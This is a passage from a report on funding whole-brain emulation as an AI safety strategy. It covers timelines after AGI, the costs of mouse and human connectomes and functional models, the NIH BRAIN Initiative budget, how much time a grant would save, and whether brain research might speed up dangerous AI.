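| Testing on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months | Each attempt needs a new scan and a check against behaviour |
| Human scan | 2 months | 4 months | Tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

Binder says the whole sequence would take about six months at the very optimistic end and could easily take more than 12. The shortest times he gives for the steps add up to seven months, so he may have rounded or allowed for some overlap. He is more pessimistic in his opening summary, where he says emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after. His own steps would take several years only with repeated failures or additional tests. He uses 12 months in his cost-effectiveness calculation.

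For the functional model, laboratories would grow human neurons, stimulate them, preserve them at chosen moments and measure what changed. Binder's fastest case needs one batch of neurons to work out the rules and another to check them, while a slower case needs three or four batches. AI could choose more informative experiments or replace many experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. With present methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one, but better algorithms could reduce that cost. Even then, Binder expects researchers to grow at least one batch to check the rules derived from simulation.

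Scanning destroys the brain, so if a team scanned a person and then discovered that it had failed to record an important protein, it could not go back for the missing data. The team would therefore need to practise on at least one mouse first, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a living animal's. Even if the emulated mouse ran faster than real time, finding out what a living mouse remembers after a month would still take a month. Binder adds that a cautious team might also test monkeys, which would lengthen his schedule.

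The human scan is easier to speed up, because thousands of machines can work on different parts of the brain at once. Binder imagines cutting the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block takes four or five days to process, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in two months would take about 96,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Binder's figure of 16,000 assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. With the slower microscopes that now achieve the necessary resolution, finishing in a year would take about 900,000.

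AI could remove much of the remaining work. Binder expects it to make tracing and proofreading neurons almost free, and it could presumably help design the microscopes and the robots that prepare tissue. But better software would not speed up physical steps such as waiting for a gel to set.

Binder is less convincing when he argues that a superintelligence probably could not find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. He reasons that any method must extract petabytes of data from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Existing ways of imaging living brains are much too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep. He admits he has not tried hard to think of alternatives. He also treats the time neurons take to mature as fixed, though a superintelligence might find a way to shorten it.

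Whether 7 to 20 months is too late depends on how quickly AI improves after AGI. If it became vastly superhuman within weeks, emulations would arrive after the most important decisions. Lifland and colleagues recently changed their model to allow for the time companies spend training each new AI system, which lowered its probability of a very fast takeoff. If the transition took two or three years, emulations could arrive during it on Binder's schedule. However, his schedule assumes that superintelligent AI removes every obstacle except physical ones. A merely human-level AGI would work more slowly, and by the time a superintelligence could build emulations, much of the danger might have passed.

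### Could the order change?

Schons and Binder both assume that emulation research will not get anything like the money now going into AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so extra money might transform the field. Schons agrees that a lack of funding is holding back work on small animals, and some supporters, including the researcher known as davidad, have proposed much faster programmes. Binder concedes that spending on the scale of the AI industry would make emulation arrive sooner, but he thinks such spending is unlikely before AGI.

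He also doubts that a small field could spend a large sum quickly, because new laboratories need years to hire and train people. If AGI is less than five years away, he expects almost no useful effect. The work also has to proceed in stages, because researchers need results from flies and fish to learn which measurements to make in mice. A programme would have to bring Schons's optimistic date forward by nearly a decade to put emulation ahead of Erdil's median, and gain about 20 years almost at once to beat Kokotajlo's forecast.

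Recent progress in image analysis is better evidence that the forecasts could be wrong. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five, partly because software can trace neurons with far less human help. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviewed predictions that neuroscientists published in 2014 and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". A forecast for the late 2040s could be as wrong as those predictions were.

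Schons replies that speeding up one stage does not speed up the others. Suppose a ten-year project is five years of proofreading and five years of laboratory work. Software that makes proofreading 80 times faster cuts the total to a little over five years, and no further improvement in proofreading can bring it below five. Software also cannot fix the limits on recording from living brains. By Schons's figures, researchers can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second, while covering a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion, 700 times as many. Schons also warns that scientists may find they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule rather than a few.

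Even if AI did speed up every stage, emulation would not necessarily arrive before AGI, because AI also speeds up AI research. AI companies benefit directly from better software, while neuroscience laboratories still have to wait for tissue. Better AI could therefore bring emulation forward by a decade without making it arrive before AGI.

A halt to AI development would change the order more directly, though governments may well never agree to one. A halt that began now, with today's AI tools, would have to last more than 20 years to reach Schons's date. Binder's schedule implies that 7 to 20 months might be enough if the halt began once AI could do most of the research. Governments would then have to stop companies from building more capable AI while allowing existing systems to run laboratories. The pause that Christiano proposes, as Mowshowitz describes it, would cover improvements to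 the algorithms of the most advanced AI and last until security and alignment were ready, so it might still allow AI to do emulation research. A stricter halt that also kept advanced AI out of neuroscience would return emulation to roughly Schons's timetable.

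## What a mouse and a human emulation would cost

Estimates for the first mouse emulation centre on about $1 billion, and those for the first human emulation range from under $10 billion to well over $100 billion. All are projections from much smaller projects. They come from neuroscientists, from Schons and from Binder's personal memo, and they exclude the cost of running an emulation. No large safety funder appears to have published its own estimate or cited cost as a reason for not funding emulation.

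### Wellcome's estimate for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse connectome with electron microscopes. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading at another $7 billion to $21 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts a breakdown from the same study, which adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons with software. The total is $8 billion to $22 billion, which covers only a wiring map, not recordings or a functional model.

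These estimates are rough. Payne estimates that proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 billion to $30 billion in total. Payne also attributes more than 95 percent of the cost to proofreading, which is about right at the top of Wellcome's range, but the share is closer to 86 percent at the bottom. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at roughly 100,000 person-years, which implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

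Proofreading cost so much because people had to check and repair neurons one at a time, while the microscopes and tracing software could run day and night. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts proofreading the female fly's brain at 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 17,000 person-years. Wellcome's figure is six times higher, presumably because a mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, so the software can make more mistakes.

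Even the estimate of 100,000 person-years may have been too low. It allows about three hours per neuron, but Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and that proofreading one costs about $1,000. At that price, a whole mouse would cost $70 billion. Proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits to the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex described earlier by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, say that this work comprehensively traced only about 1,500 neurons, and infer that a whole mouse would cost tens of billions of dollars.

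### How far automation has cut proofreading

PATHFINDER, the tracing tool from Google Research, has made the largest measured difference. It proposes ways to join neuron fragments and scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron, so it rejects many errors that people used to catch. Its developers tested it on the axons, or output fibres, in a block of mouse cortex, and projected the 80-fold saving for a whole mouse brain from that test.

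Dividing Wellcome's figures by 80 gives about 1,250 person-years and a cost of roughly $90 million to $260 million. That is about what imaging would cost, and Zanichelli and colleagues also describe the two costs as comparable.

A later result from Google suggests that more proofreading remains. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe training an AI model on 1,795 real axons to generate artificial ones, then adding those to PATHFINDER's training data. Reconstruction errors fell by 4.4 percent, which they equate to saving 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading would have taken about 3,600 person-years before the improvement. At Wellcome's implied rates, that would cost $250 million to $750 million. The reduction since 2023 would then be about 28-fold, still enough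 to make proofreading one large cost among several instead of nearly the whole cost.

Other tools automate particular decisions. *Autoproof* (2025) reports that a model used on the male fly's nervous system could achieve 90 percent of the useful merges with 20 percent of the human effort. The model then processed a million loose fragments that nobody had checked and produced about 200,000 merges reliable enough to accept without review. These merges raised the completeness of the fly's connectivity by only 1.3 percentage points, so completing the last part of a connectome can take many corrections.

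In late 2025, general-purpose language models were still worse than human experts at the three proofreading tasks tested in *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025). By June 2026, a specialised model described in *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) had matched human accuracy at repairing splits and spotting false merges in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. It was trained on expert decisions from a set of more than 716,000. The model is less reliable on tissue unlike its training data, so each new species or brain region may still need some expert labelling.

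E11 Bio's protein barcodes make neurons easier to trace in brain images. In a pilot study, Payne and colleagues followed labelled neurons eight times as far before the first error as they could with a single-colour label. The sample was a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The barcodes also let software reconnect a neuron across a gap where a tissue section was lost or damaged, which better tracing software alone may not be able to do. According to the team, nobody has traced neurons through a cube of sliced tissue even one millimetre wide, and a mouse brain contains about 500 cubes of that size.

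These advances have brought forecasts for a first mouse connectome down to between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to produce one for $100 million in five years, about a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate. E11 Bio has an interest in a low figure because it is seeking partners for its method. Schons gives $100 million in one place and the "low hundreds of millions" in another, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

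No one has yet tested these forecasts on a whole mouse. In 2016 the American government began a $100 million effort to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain (The New York Times, 2025). E11 Bio hopes to map 500 times as much tissue for the same money. The comparison is slightly unfair because the American project also recorded the living mouse's neural activity, but the gap is still very large. Januszewski and Rieger, whose own tools account for much of the progress, still call the reconstruction of entire mammalian brains "far out of reach".

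### Scaling the scan to a human brain

Binder starts from an estimate that electron microscopes need 80 microscope-years to scan a mouse brain, for example 20 machines working for four years. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. A machine that images 200 million voxels a second covers about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> a year, so it would need just under 80 years. Binder also mentions a speed of 100 million voxels a second, which would double the time. The scan must be a projection, since the main American programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, but Binder writes as though it had already taken place.

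A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, by the figures in Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. That is 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Binder prices an electron microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million and expects maintenance over three to five years to cost about as much again. He estimates the total to be on the order of $100 billion, but his ranges give a scan cost of about $40 billion if the cheapest machines last five years each, and more than $1 trillion if the most expensive last three.

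Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper because it uses light microscopes, but today's systems are too slow to save much. They would need 900,000 microscope-years, which comes to nearly $70 billion if each machine costs $300,000 and lasts four years. The combined design that Binder hopes for would work 56 times faster, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. At up to $250,000 each, they would cost about $4 billion. A team willing to wait four years could buy a quarter as many for about $1 billion.

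Nobody has built this production line, and the $4 billion covers only its microscopes. Binder estimates that preparing the tissue in one year would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots of similar cost. He does not price the antibodies and other consumables, although the expanded tissue would fill thousands of cubic metres. He also assumes a single round of imaging. A microscope can image four to six kinds of protein in each round, so mapping 20 kinds would take about four rounds and raise the imaging cost to roughly $16 billion.

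Data storage is another large cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than 2,000 times as much as for a mouse brain. Binder starts from about one zettabyte and assumes that software can compress it a hundredfold. Storing the compressed data with a commercial cloud service would still cost about $2.4 billion a year, though buying the hardware might cost $100 million to $500 million. A team could avoid some of this expense by tracing neurons as the images arrive and then discarding the raw data.

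Proofreading would have to improve far more for a human than for a mouse. Experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct a sample of human cortex, which implies about 300 billion hours for the whole brain. Cutting that time 80-fold would still leave nearly two million person-years of work, costing at least $130 billion at Wellcome's implied rates. Schons calculates that a $1 billion budget allows a total of about $10 per neuron for a mouse connectome but one cent for a human one. Every estimate of the human cost in the tens of billions of dollars or below therefore depends on software doing almost all the proofreading.

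### The functional model

The cost of a functional model is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. Under Binder's scheme for growing and stimulating neurons in the laboratory, each measurement would cost about $30 to $100. Each neuron yields only one measurement, because preserving it for analysis kills it.

| Measurements | Approximate cost of a one-year programme |
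|---|---|
| 10 thousand | $5 million |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion |

Researchers worked out the classic rule for how one type of synapse strengthens or weakens from a few hundred recordings. Detailed models of a single chemical pathway inside a neuron have needed 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, so if 1,000 measurements were enough for each type, a million would cover them all. But the rules might also depend on which other neurons a cell connects to, or on which hormones are present. Repeating the whole set under 100 combinations of these conditions would take 100 million measurements.

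Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain, and buying more measurements of the same kind would not fix that. But Binder expects the field to pay for most of this work only once. He argues that people differ mainly in their wiring, so the rules learned for the first emulation should largely carry over to later ones.

### Why the totals differ

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions. Both figures are optimistic, as are the dates that go with them, and Schons says the true cost could easily be ten times higher.

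The $1 billion for a mouse looks low beside Wellcome's estimate of $8 billion to $22 billion for the wiring alone. Proofreading accounts for almost all of the difference. With proofreading largely automated, a connectome might cost a few hundred million dollars, leaving most of the budget for recordings and modelling. That would pay for a million measurements on cultured neurons, but not a hundred million. Schons expects to get the rules mainly from scans and recordings of the same small animals, so the mouse budget also depends on those rules transferring to mice.

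Schons gives two figures for humans that seem to conflict. A first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, yet a complete emulation, which needs a connectome, would cost only tens of billions. The first figure simply multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 and assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage. The second is a forecast for the late 2040s, when equipment should be cheaper, though Schons does not explain the difference. Binder also estimates about $100 billion for electron microscopy, but that covers only imaging, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

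Binder's $4 billion estimate for expansion microscopy is lower mainly because it covers less. Adding four rounds of imaging and a functional model based on 100 million measurements brings the total to between $21 billion and $26 billion before labour and storage, which is within Schons's range. With one round of imaging and a million measurements, the total would stay close to $4 billion. Most of the disagreement about the human cost is therefore about how much molecular detail an emulation needs, which no one yet knows. Schons's estimate is also for a generic human brain, and copying a particular person might require more detail.

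### Beside a safety funder's budget

At Schons's price, a mouse emulation would take about a year of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding. Spread over ten years, it would cost $100 million a year, which Coefficient Giving could afford. That annual cost would be more than a quarter of Longview Philanthropy's projected 2026 total and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire budget.

A human emulation programme costing $30 billion over 20 years would need $1.5 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $1.4 billion that the four large safety funders will together give to all AI safety work in 2026. If their budgets keep growing as fast as they have recently, they will soon exceed the programme's annual cost, but a tenfold overrun of the kind Schons warns about would push that cost above their budgets again.

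Supporters can reply that no single funder has to pay for the whole programme. Researchers have to work in stages anyway, so a funder could pay for one stage and stop if the results were poor. Several useful pieces of work cost tens of millions of dollars or less:

- Mapping another fly-sized brain should cost a few hundred thousand dollars once software does most of the proofreading, by Schons's estimate.
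- A pilot programme of 10,000 measurements on cultured neurons would cost about $5 million, according to Binder.
- The project that combines a zebrafish's wiring with recordings of its activity has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper.
- The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) features Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome and who now wants to apply the technique across biology.
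- Studies of whether researchers can infer a brain's activity from its structure and molecules would probably cost tens of millions. Schons considers this work surprisingly neglected, and mammal emulations may depend on it.
- Once a laboratory has paid for its microscopes and methods, each further mouse connectome might cost tens of millions, or Payne suggests as little as $10 million.

A full emulation of a fly or larval fish would cost more, probably about $100 million. Schons would spend the money on an industrial process for recording and scanning many small brains, so that researchers could test which biological details matter. Coefficient Giving has already made a larger grant, the $160 million for Resolution.

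Whether a cheap early stage is worth funding depends on the funder's goal. If the goal is a human emulation that reduces AI risk, a $10 million grant would cover one part in 3,000 of a $30 billion programme and would achieve its purpose only if other people paid for nearly all the rest. The funder would have to include the risk that they never do when estimating the chance of failure. The remaining cost matters much less to a funder who expects a fly emulation or a better microscope to be useful for safety in its own right. An early failure could also save money, because if $100 million of work could not produce a faithful fly emulation, funders would have good reason not to spend $1 billion on a mouse.

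## How much a safety grant adds to existing science budgets

Government agencies and large foundations already fund some of the cheap early work on emulation, mostly to understand and treat brain disease. A safety donor who funds the same work may therefore make little difference. No large safety funder appears to have given this as its reason for passing over emulation. Muehlhauser described similar reasoning when he wrote that his colleagues often thought another funder was better suited to a good project, but he wasn't writing about emulation.

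### Public money for brain mapping

The American BRAIN Initiative, which ten institutes of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) run, is probably the most important public programme for connectomics. Congress funds it through the institutes' ordinary budgets, known as base funding, and through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set extra payments in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and each fiscal year ends on 30 September. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the amounts for 2022 to 2025, and The Transmitter reported those for 2026.

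| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Congress halved the BRAIN Initiative's base funding in 2023, when the Cures Act payment was unusually large, and did not restore it when the payment shrank. As a result, the initiative's budget fell by more than half in two years. The Cures Act also supports NIH's work on precision medicine, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the two programs' combined loss in 2025 at $280 million, including $81 million for the BRAIN Initiative.

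Congress passed the 2026 increase in early February, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The increase may not last, because 2026 is the final year of Cures Act payments. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million in 2027, which would return base funding to its 2022 level. The House bill for 2027 contains no Cures Act money, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If base funding stayed at $234 million and nothing replaced the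 rest of the 2026 money, the 2027 budget would be 45 percent below that of 2026 and about a third of the 2023 peak.

NIH has also begun to pay for some grants several years in advance. A five-year grant of $1 million a year then takes $5 million from one year's budget, so the same appropriation funds fewer new projects.

Connectomics gets only a small part of this money. In 2023 NIH announced 11 grants under its BRAIN CONNECTS programme and expected them to total $150 million over five years. That is $30 million a year, or 7 percent of the initiative's 2026 budget. The grants are meant to show that mapping an entire mammalian brain is feasible. NIH will use the results to decide whether to pay for complete wiring diagrams in a "potential" second five-year period.

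Individual projects are smaller still. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* entry for a Harvard-led centre on mouse connectomics lists a $3.3 million award in 2024. The Allen Institute's project to build an electron microscopy pipeline for whole mouse brains received $5.6 million that year, according to NIH RePORTER. A donor giving $9 million a year could have doubled both. NIH has since invited applications for three to six further technology projects, with about $10 million available in the first year, according to *RFA-NS-27-015*, FindMyMoney.App's listing of the call. NIH encourages companies to apply to the BRAIN Initiative directly, so an emulation start-up could try for public money before approaching a safety donor.

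The American figures understate the existing funding that a safety grant would add to. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran for ten years until 2023, and China has a national brain programme. Wellcome, which published the 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome, is one of Britain's largest funders of biomedical research. Google's researchers build tracing software such as PATHFINDER and work with Harvard and Janelia on the zebrafish. All of these do broader work than emulation, but their microscopes, software and data would help anyone trying to emulate a brain.

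### What the cuts do to the argument

When agencies have less money, a donor's grant is more likely to pay for work that would otherwise not happen. In a letter hosted by IOCDF (2025), a charity for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, advocates told Congress that the BRAIN Initiative had funded half of the proposals it received in 2024 and would fund fewer than a fifth in 2025. If a donor picked one of these proposals at random, NIH would have had an even chance of funding it anyway at the 2024 rate, so half the benefit would be due to the donor. At the rate forecast for 2025, the donor's share would rise to at least 80 percent, which would raise the grant's score in basis points per billion dollars by at least 60 percent.

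The real change is probably smaller. The letter was part of a campaign for more money, and its figure for 2025 was a forecast. Donors also look for the strongest proposals, which NIH is more likely to fund even in a bad year.

A donor could avoid much of the problem by paying for things that NIH doesn't. The initiative's stated priorities include an atlas of brain cell types, maps of connectivity, tools for reaching particular kinds of cell, and research on how the brain controls behaviour, but not running a copy of a brain. Binder says almost nobody is working on a serious programme to learn the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, so a grant for that would displace very little money. But he also thinks it is the investment least likely to succeed before AGI, because researchers may need AI nearly that capable to make much progress. Scanning is more likely to succeed, but other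 funders are already paying for it.

### Private money and the size of the field

E11 Bio, which develops the protein barcodes for tracing neurons, describes itself as "philanthropically-funded" in its announcement of the method (E11 Bio, 2024). Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* lists E11 Bio's supporters as Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley and Susan Bechtel Foundation, without giving amounts. None of the four large safety funders is on the list. The portfolio presents E11 Bio's purpose as speeding up neuroscience and improving health, so E11 Bio can attract donors who have no interest in AI risk.

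Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, has investors instead. One of them, Untapped Ventures, says the company's first round raised $3.5 million and was led by the technology company Protocol Labs. That is about as much as the Harvard mouse project received from NIH in one year.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation itself, though they warn that the number is hard to pin down. They hope their report will attract more people, and they argue that in such a small field, one person joining or leaving can change its direction. If so, a grant that brings in a few good researchers could matter a great deal.

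Binder thinks funding specifically for emulation is "probably in the low tens of millions annually", but gives no breakdown. Elsewhere he says a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times current annual spending, which implies $20 million to $100 million. The headcount isn't enough to establish the total. At $100,000 each, 500 people would cost $50 million a year before any equipment, but the true number could be well below 500, and many may be students or may work on emulation only part of the time.

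BRAIN CONNECTS alone spends about as much as Binder's lower figure, so he presumably left it out. Whether to include it is a matter of judgement. Although emulation isn't NIH's goal, an emulation programme would need a method for mapping a whole mouse brain.

### A small grant or a large one

A grant would add a lot to current spending on emulation research alone, which is a reason to make one. The objection that it would add little to what others spend depends on counting other research too. The table shows how long $100 million would cover each kind of spending at its current rate.

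| Spending | Amount per year | How long $100 million would last |
|---|---|---|
| All neuroscience | About $30 billion | About a day |
| Neuroscience relevant to how the brain computes | $0.5 billion to $4 billion | 9 days to 10 weeks |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million | 12 weeks |
| BRAIN CONNECTS | About $30 million | More than 3 years |
| Work aimed at emulation | Low tens of millions | Several years |

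The amounts for the BRAIN Initiative and its connectomics programme come from appropriations and planned awards. The others are Binder's estimates, including the wide range in the second row. In the body of his memo, he puts global funding for basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, a figure from Zanichelli and colleagues, who gave no source. A footnote gives Claude's sceptical response, with $2 billion to $4 billion as a more reasonable range. The appendix uses $2 billion to $4 billion for "computation-relevant basic neuroscience" in one calculation and $1 billion to $2 billion in the next.

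The lowest of these totals is hard to believe, since the BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023. Some of that went to clinical work and other research outside Binder's category, but one American programme is unlikely to have received more than the whole world spent on basic neuroscience. Depending on which total is right, $100 million is between 2.5 and 20 percent of a year's relevant research. The choice of total mainly affects Binder's estimate of how much the same money would speed up AI. It doesn't affect his estimate of how much sooner emulation would arrive, which compares the grant only with other spending on emulation.

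The right row to compare against depends on the grant. The large budgets mostly pay for disease research that would never produce an emulation, so dividing a grant by $30 billion makes almost any project look pointless. But dividing by emulation spending alone ignores the tools that general neuroscience supplies. A donor considering a faster microscope should compare the grant with what NIH, Google and others spend on imaging. For a programme on the rules of learning, the smallest row is the better guide.

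### How many months a grant would save

Binder asks how much $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the wait for emulation after it. He expects that wait to be about 12 months. For each possible date of AGI he guesses how much other people will have spent on emulation by then, and how many months all of that work, including the donor's, will take off the wait. He then credits the donor with a share of those months in proportion to the money:

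months saved by the grant = months saved by the whole field × $100 million ÷ ($100 million + others' spending)

If AGI is five years away, he expects others to spend $250 million, so the grant would be about 30 percent of the total. The field saves one month, and the donor's share of that is 0.3 months, or nine days.

| Years until AGI | Others' spending | Grant's share of total | Months saved by the field | Months saved by the grant |
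|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column barely changes over the first three rows because two effects nearly cancel. If AGI is 10 years away instead of three, the field has time to save four times as many months, but other people's spending also grows, so the grant's share falls from a half to about a seventh. At 20 years the effects no longer cancel, because the field saves only 50% more than at 10 years while the grant's share falls by a factor of five. The grant then saves about three days.

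Binder thinks the field as a whole saves so little because AI will redo most of its work. AI that can replace researchers could write better tracing software in days than people had written in years, making the earlier software almost worthless. Equipment, data and practical know-how might stay useful longer. But a mouse connectome finished before AGI would help only if it had captured the right molecules, and nobody can check that without a functional model.

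He also thinks the functional model will determine the length of the wait. Researchers can scan mice and build microscopes while they are still working out the rules, so doing so earlier wouldn't bring the end date forward. This fits poorly with his own schedule, which puts mouse testing and the human scan after the functional model. A laboratory that had already practised on several mice might finish the tests faster. Thousands of microscopes built in advance could also shorten the human scan, although $100 million would pay for only a few hundred at today's prices.

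All the numbers in the table are estimates. The projection of future spending assumes that the field grows from tens of millions of dollars a year to an average of $150 million a year over two decades. Binder estimated the months saved by the field by judgement, without a calculation, and the grant's estimated effect is directly proportional to that number. If everyone's work before AGI could remove half of the 12-month wait, a $100 million grant made five years ahead would save 1.8 months, six times his figure. If the field did everything in advance, it would save the full 12 months, and the grant's share would be about three and a half months.

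Dividing credit in proportion to spending also assumes that every dollar contributes equally. A donor who paid for something essential that nobody else would fund could deserve much more than a proportional share, and one who paid for a twelfth similar microscope could deserve less.

### How quickly the field could spend more

A billion dollars would equal at least a decade of emulation funding at current rates, but Binder doesn't think it would buy a decade of progress. Spread over five years, the money would come to $400,000 a year for each of the 500 people in the field, on top of their existing funding. Most of it would have to go to people who don't yet work on emulation and would need years of training.

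Binder allows for this in a rougher table, where a $10 million grant saves 0.15 months, $100 million saves 0.3 and $1 billion saves 0.5. The average dollar in the largest grant therefore saves a thirtieth as much time as one in the smallest. These figures don't follow from the formula above, which would give about 0.04 months for a $10 million grant if AGI were five years away. Binder seems to have assumed that the first few million dollars would go to unusually good opportunities, which is plausible in a neglected field, but he doesn't name them.

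Spending on equipment is easier to expand, because a donor can buy microscopes or rent computers without first training a neuroscientist, though somebody has to run them. The cuts at NIH may also have made recruitment easier. If most applicants to the BRAIN Initiative now fail to get grants, some experienced researchers with working laboratories should be willing to accept emulation funding. They could start sooner than new graduates, and hiring them would take less from other research than it would have in 2023. But they are still more likely to know how to image tissue than how to work out what a synapse does over several days.

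## Whether brain research would speed up dangerous AI

If emulation research speeds up dangerous AI, funding it does harm, and larger grants do more. This is a more serious objection than emulation arriving too late or costing too much, which would only waste the grant. No large safety funder appears to have given the risk of speeding up AI as its official reason for avoiding the subject. The argument comes from outside researchers and from funders' advisers and staff writing in a personal capacity, and they disagree about how much it matters. Tsvibt, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thinks the danger outweighs the benefits. Binder thinks $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day.

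### Origins of the argument

Carl Shulman wrote in a forum comment in the early 2010s that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and the Future of Humanity Institute thought the world would probably be safer if emulation came before other AGI, though further analysis could change their minds. He was much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra money. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested that knowledge from scanning and neuroscience might make powerful AI possible well before emulation. If so, Shulman wrote, paying for better scanning would mainly make AI arrive sooner and shift it towards neuromorphic designs, which use principles taken from the brain without copying any person. Salamon raised the same concern in a talk on her joint work with Shulman.

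In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Nick Bostrom wrote that emulation efforts would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, he discussed whether to promote emulation and described the link between the two as a case of "technology coupling", in which developing one technology tends to bring about another. A funder who speeds up emulation may therefore have to accept neuromorphic AI as well.

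The argument is that nobody can run a brain scan without a functional model, so emulation researchers would have to learn how neurons compute and how experience changes them. They would learn this gradually, and some of it would be useful before the rest was known. AI developers would be the first to use it, because they need only something that works, while an emulation needs every part to match a human brain.

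Suppose a laboratory discovers the rule that determines which synapses one type of neuron strengthens after a single experience. An emulation team would still need the rules for hundreds of other types, a brain scan, and a way to test the emulation. An AI company could try the rule in an artificial network the following week, hoping to make its models learn from fewer examples. The rule might not help, since a method that suits living cells could be worse than the ones AI companies already use. But testing it would cost little, and the company would need only a few such discoveries to work.

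### Partial brain emulations

In a 2026 essay, the fullest current version of the argument, tsvibt calls emulation research harmful by default. The essay focuses on partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or mechanism of the brain that fall short of a whole person. They need not speak or think, and an accurate simulation of a single neuron over a long period would count. Tsvibt also uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to build such models.

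Tsvibt thinks a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity, despite serious risks. An emulated person could improve their own intelligence and might then find a way to prevent AGI from killing everyone. But solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be "quite bad", because it would give AI developers some of the mechanisms behind human intelligence without the human values that are supposed to make an emulation safe.

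Most projects would probably end in that middle range because some features of the brain are much easier to study than others. Large parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have a similar structure throughout, while other regions contain many small circuits that each work differently. With extra money, researchers would finish the easy parts sooner but still get stuck on the hard ones. Tsvibt suspects that a brain without many of the harder features can still be capable, but not humane.

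In the earlier example of a hypothetical $50 million project, a one in ten chance of harmful spillover halved the grant's score from 20 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. A three in ten chance would lower it to minus 10, and the funder would do better to keep the money. Tsvibt's conclusion therefore holds only if partial success is much more likely than complete success, or if it would do much more harm than complete success would do good.

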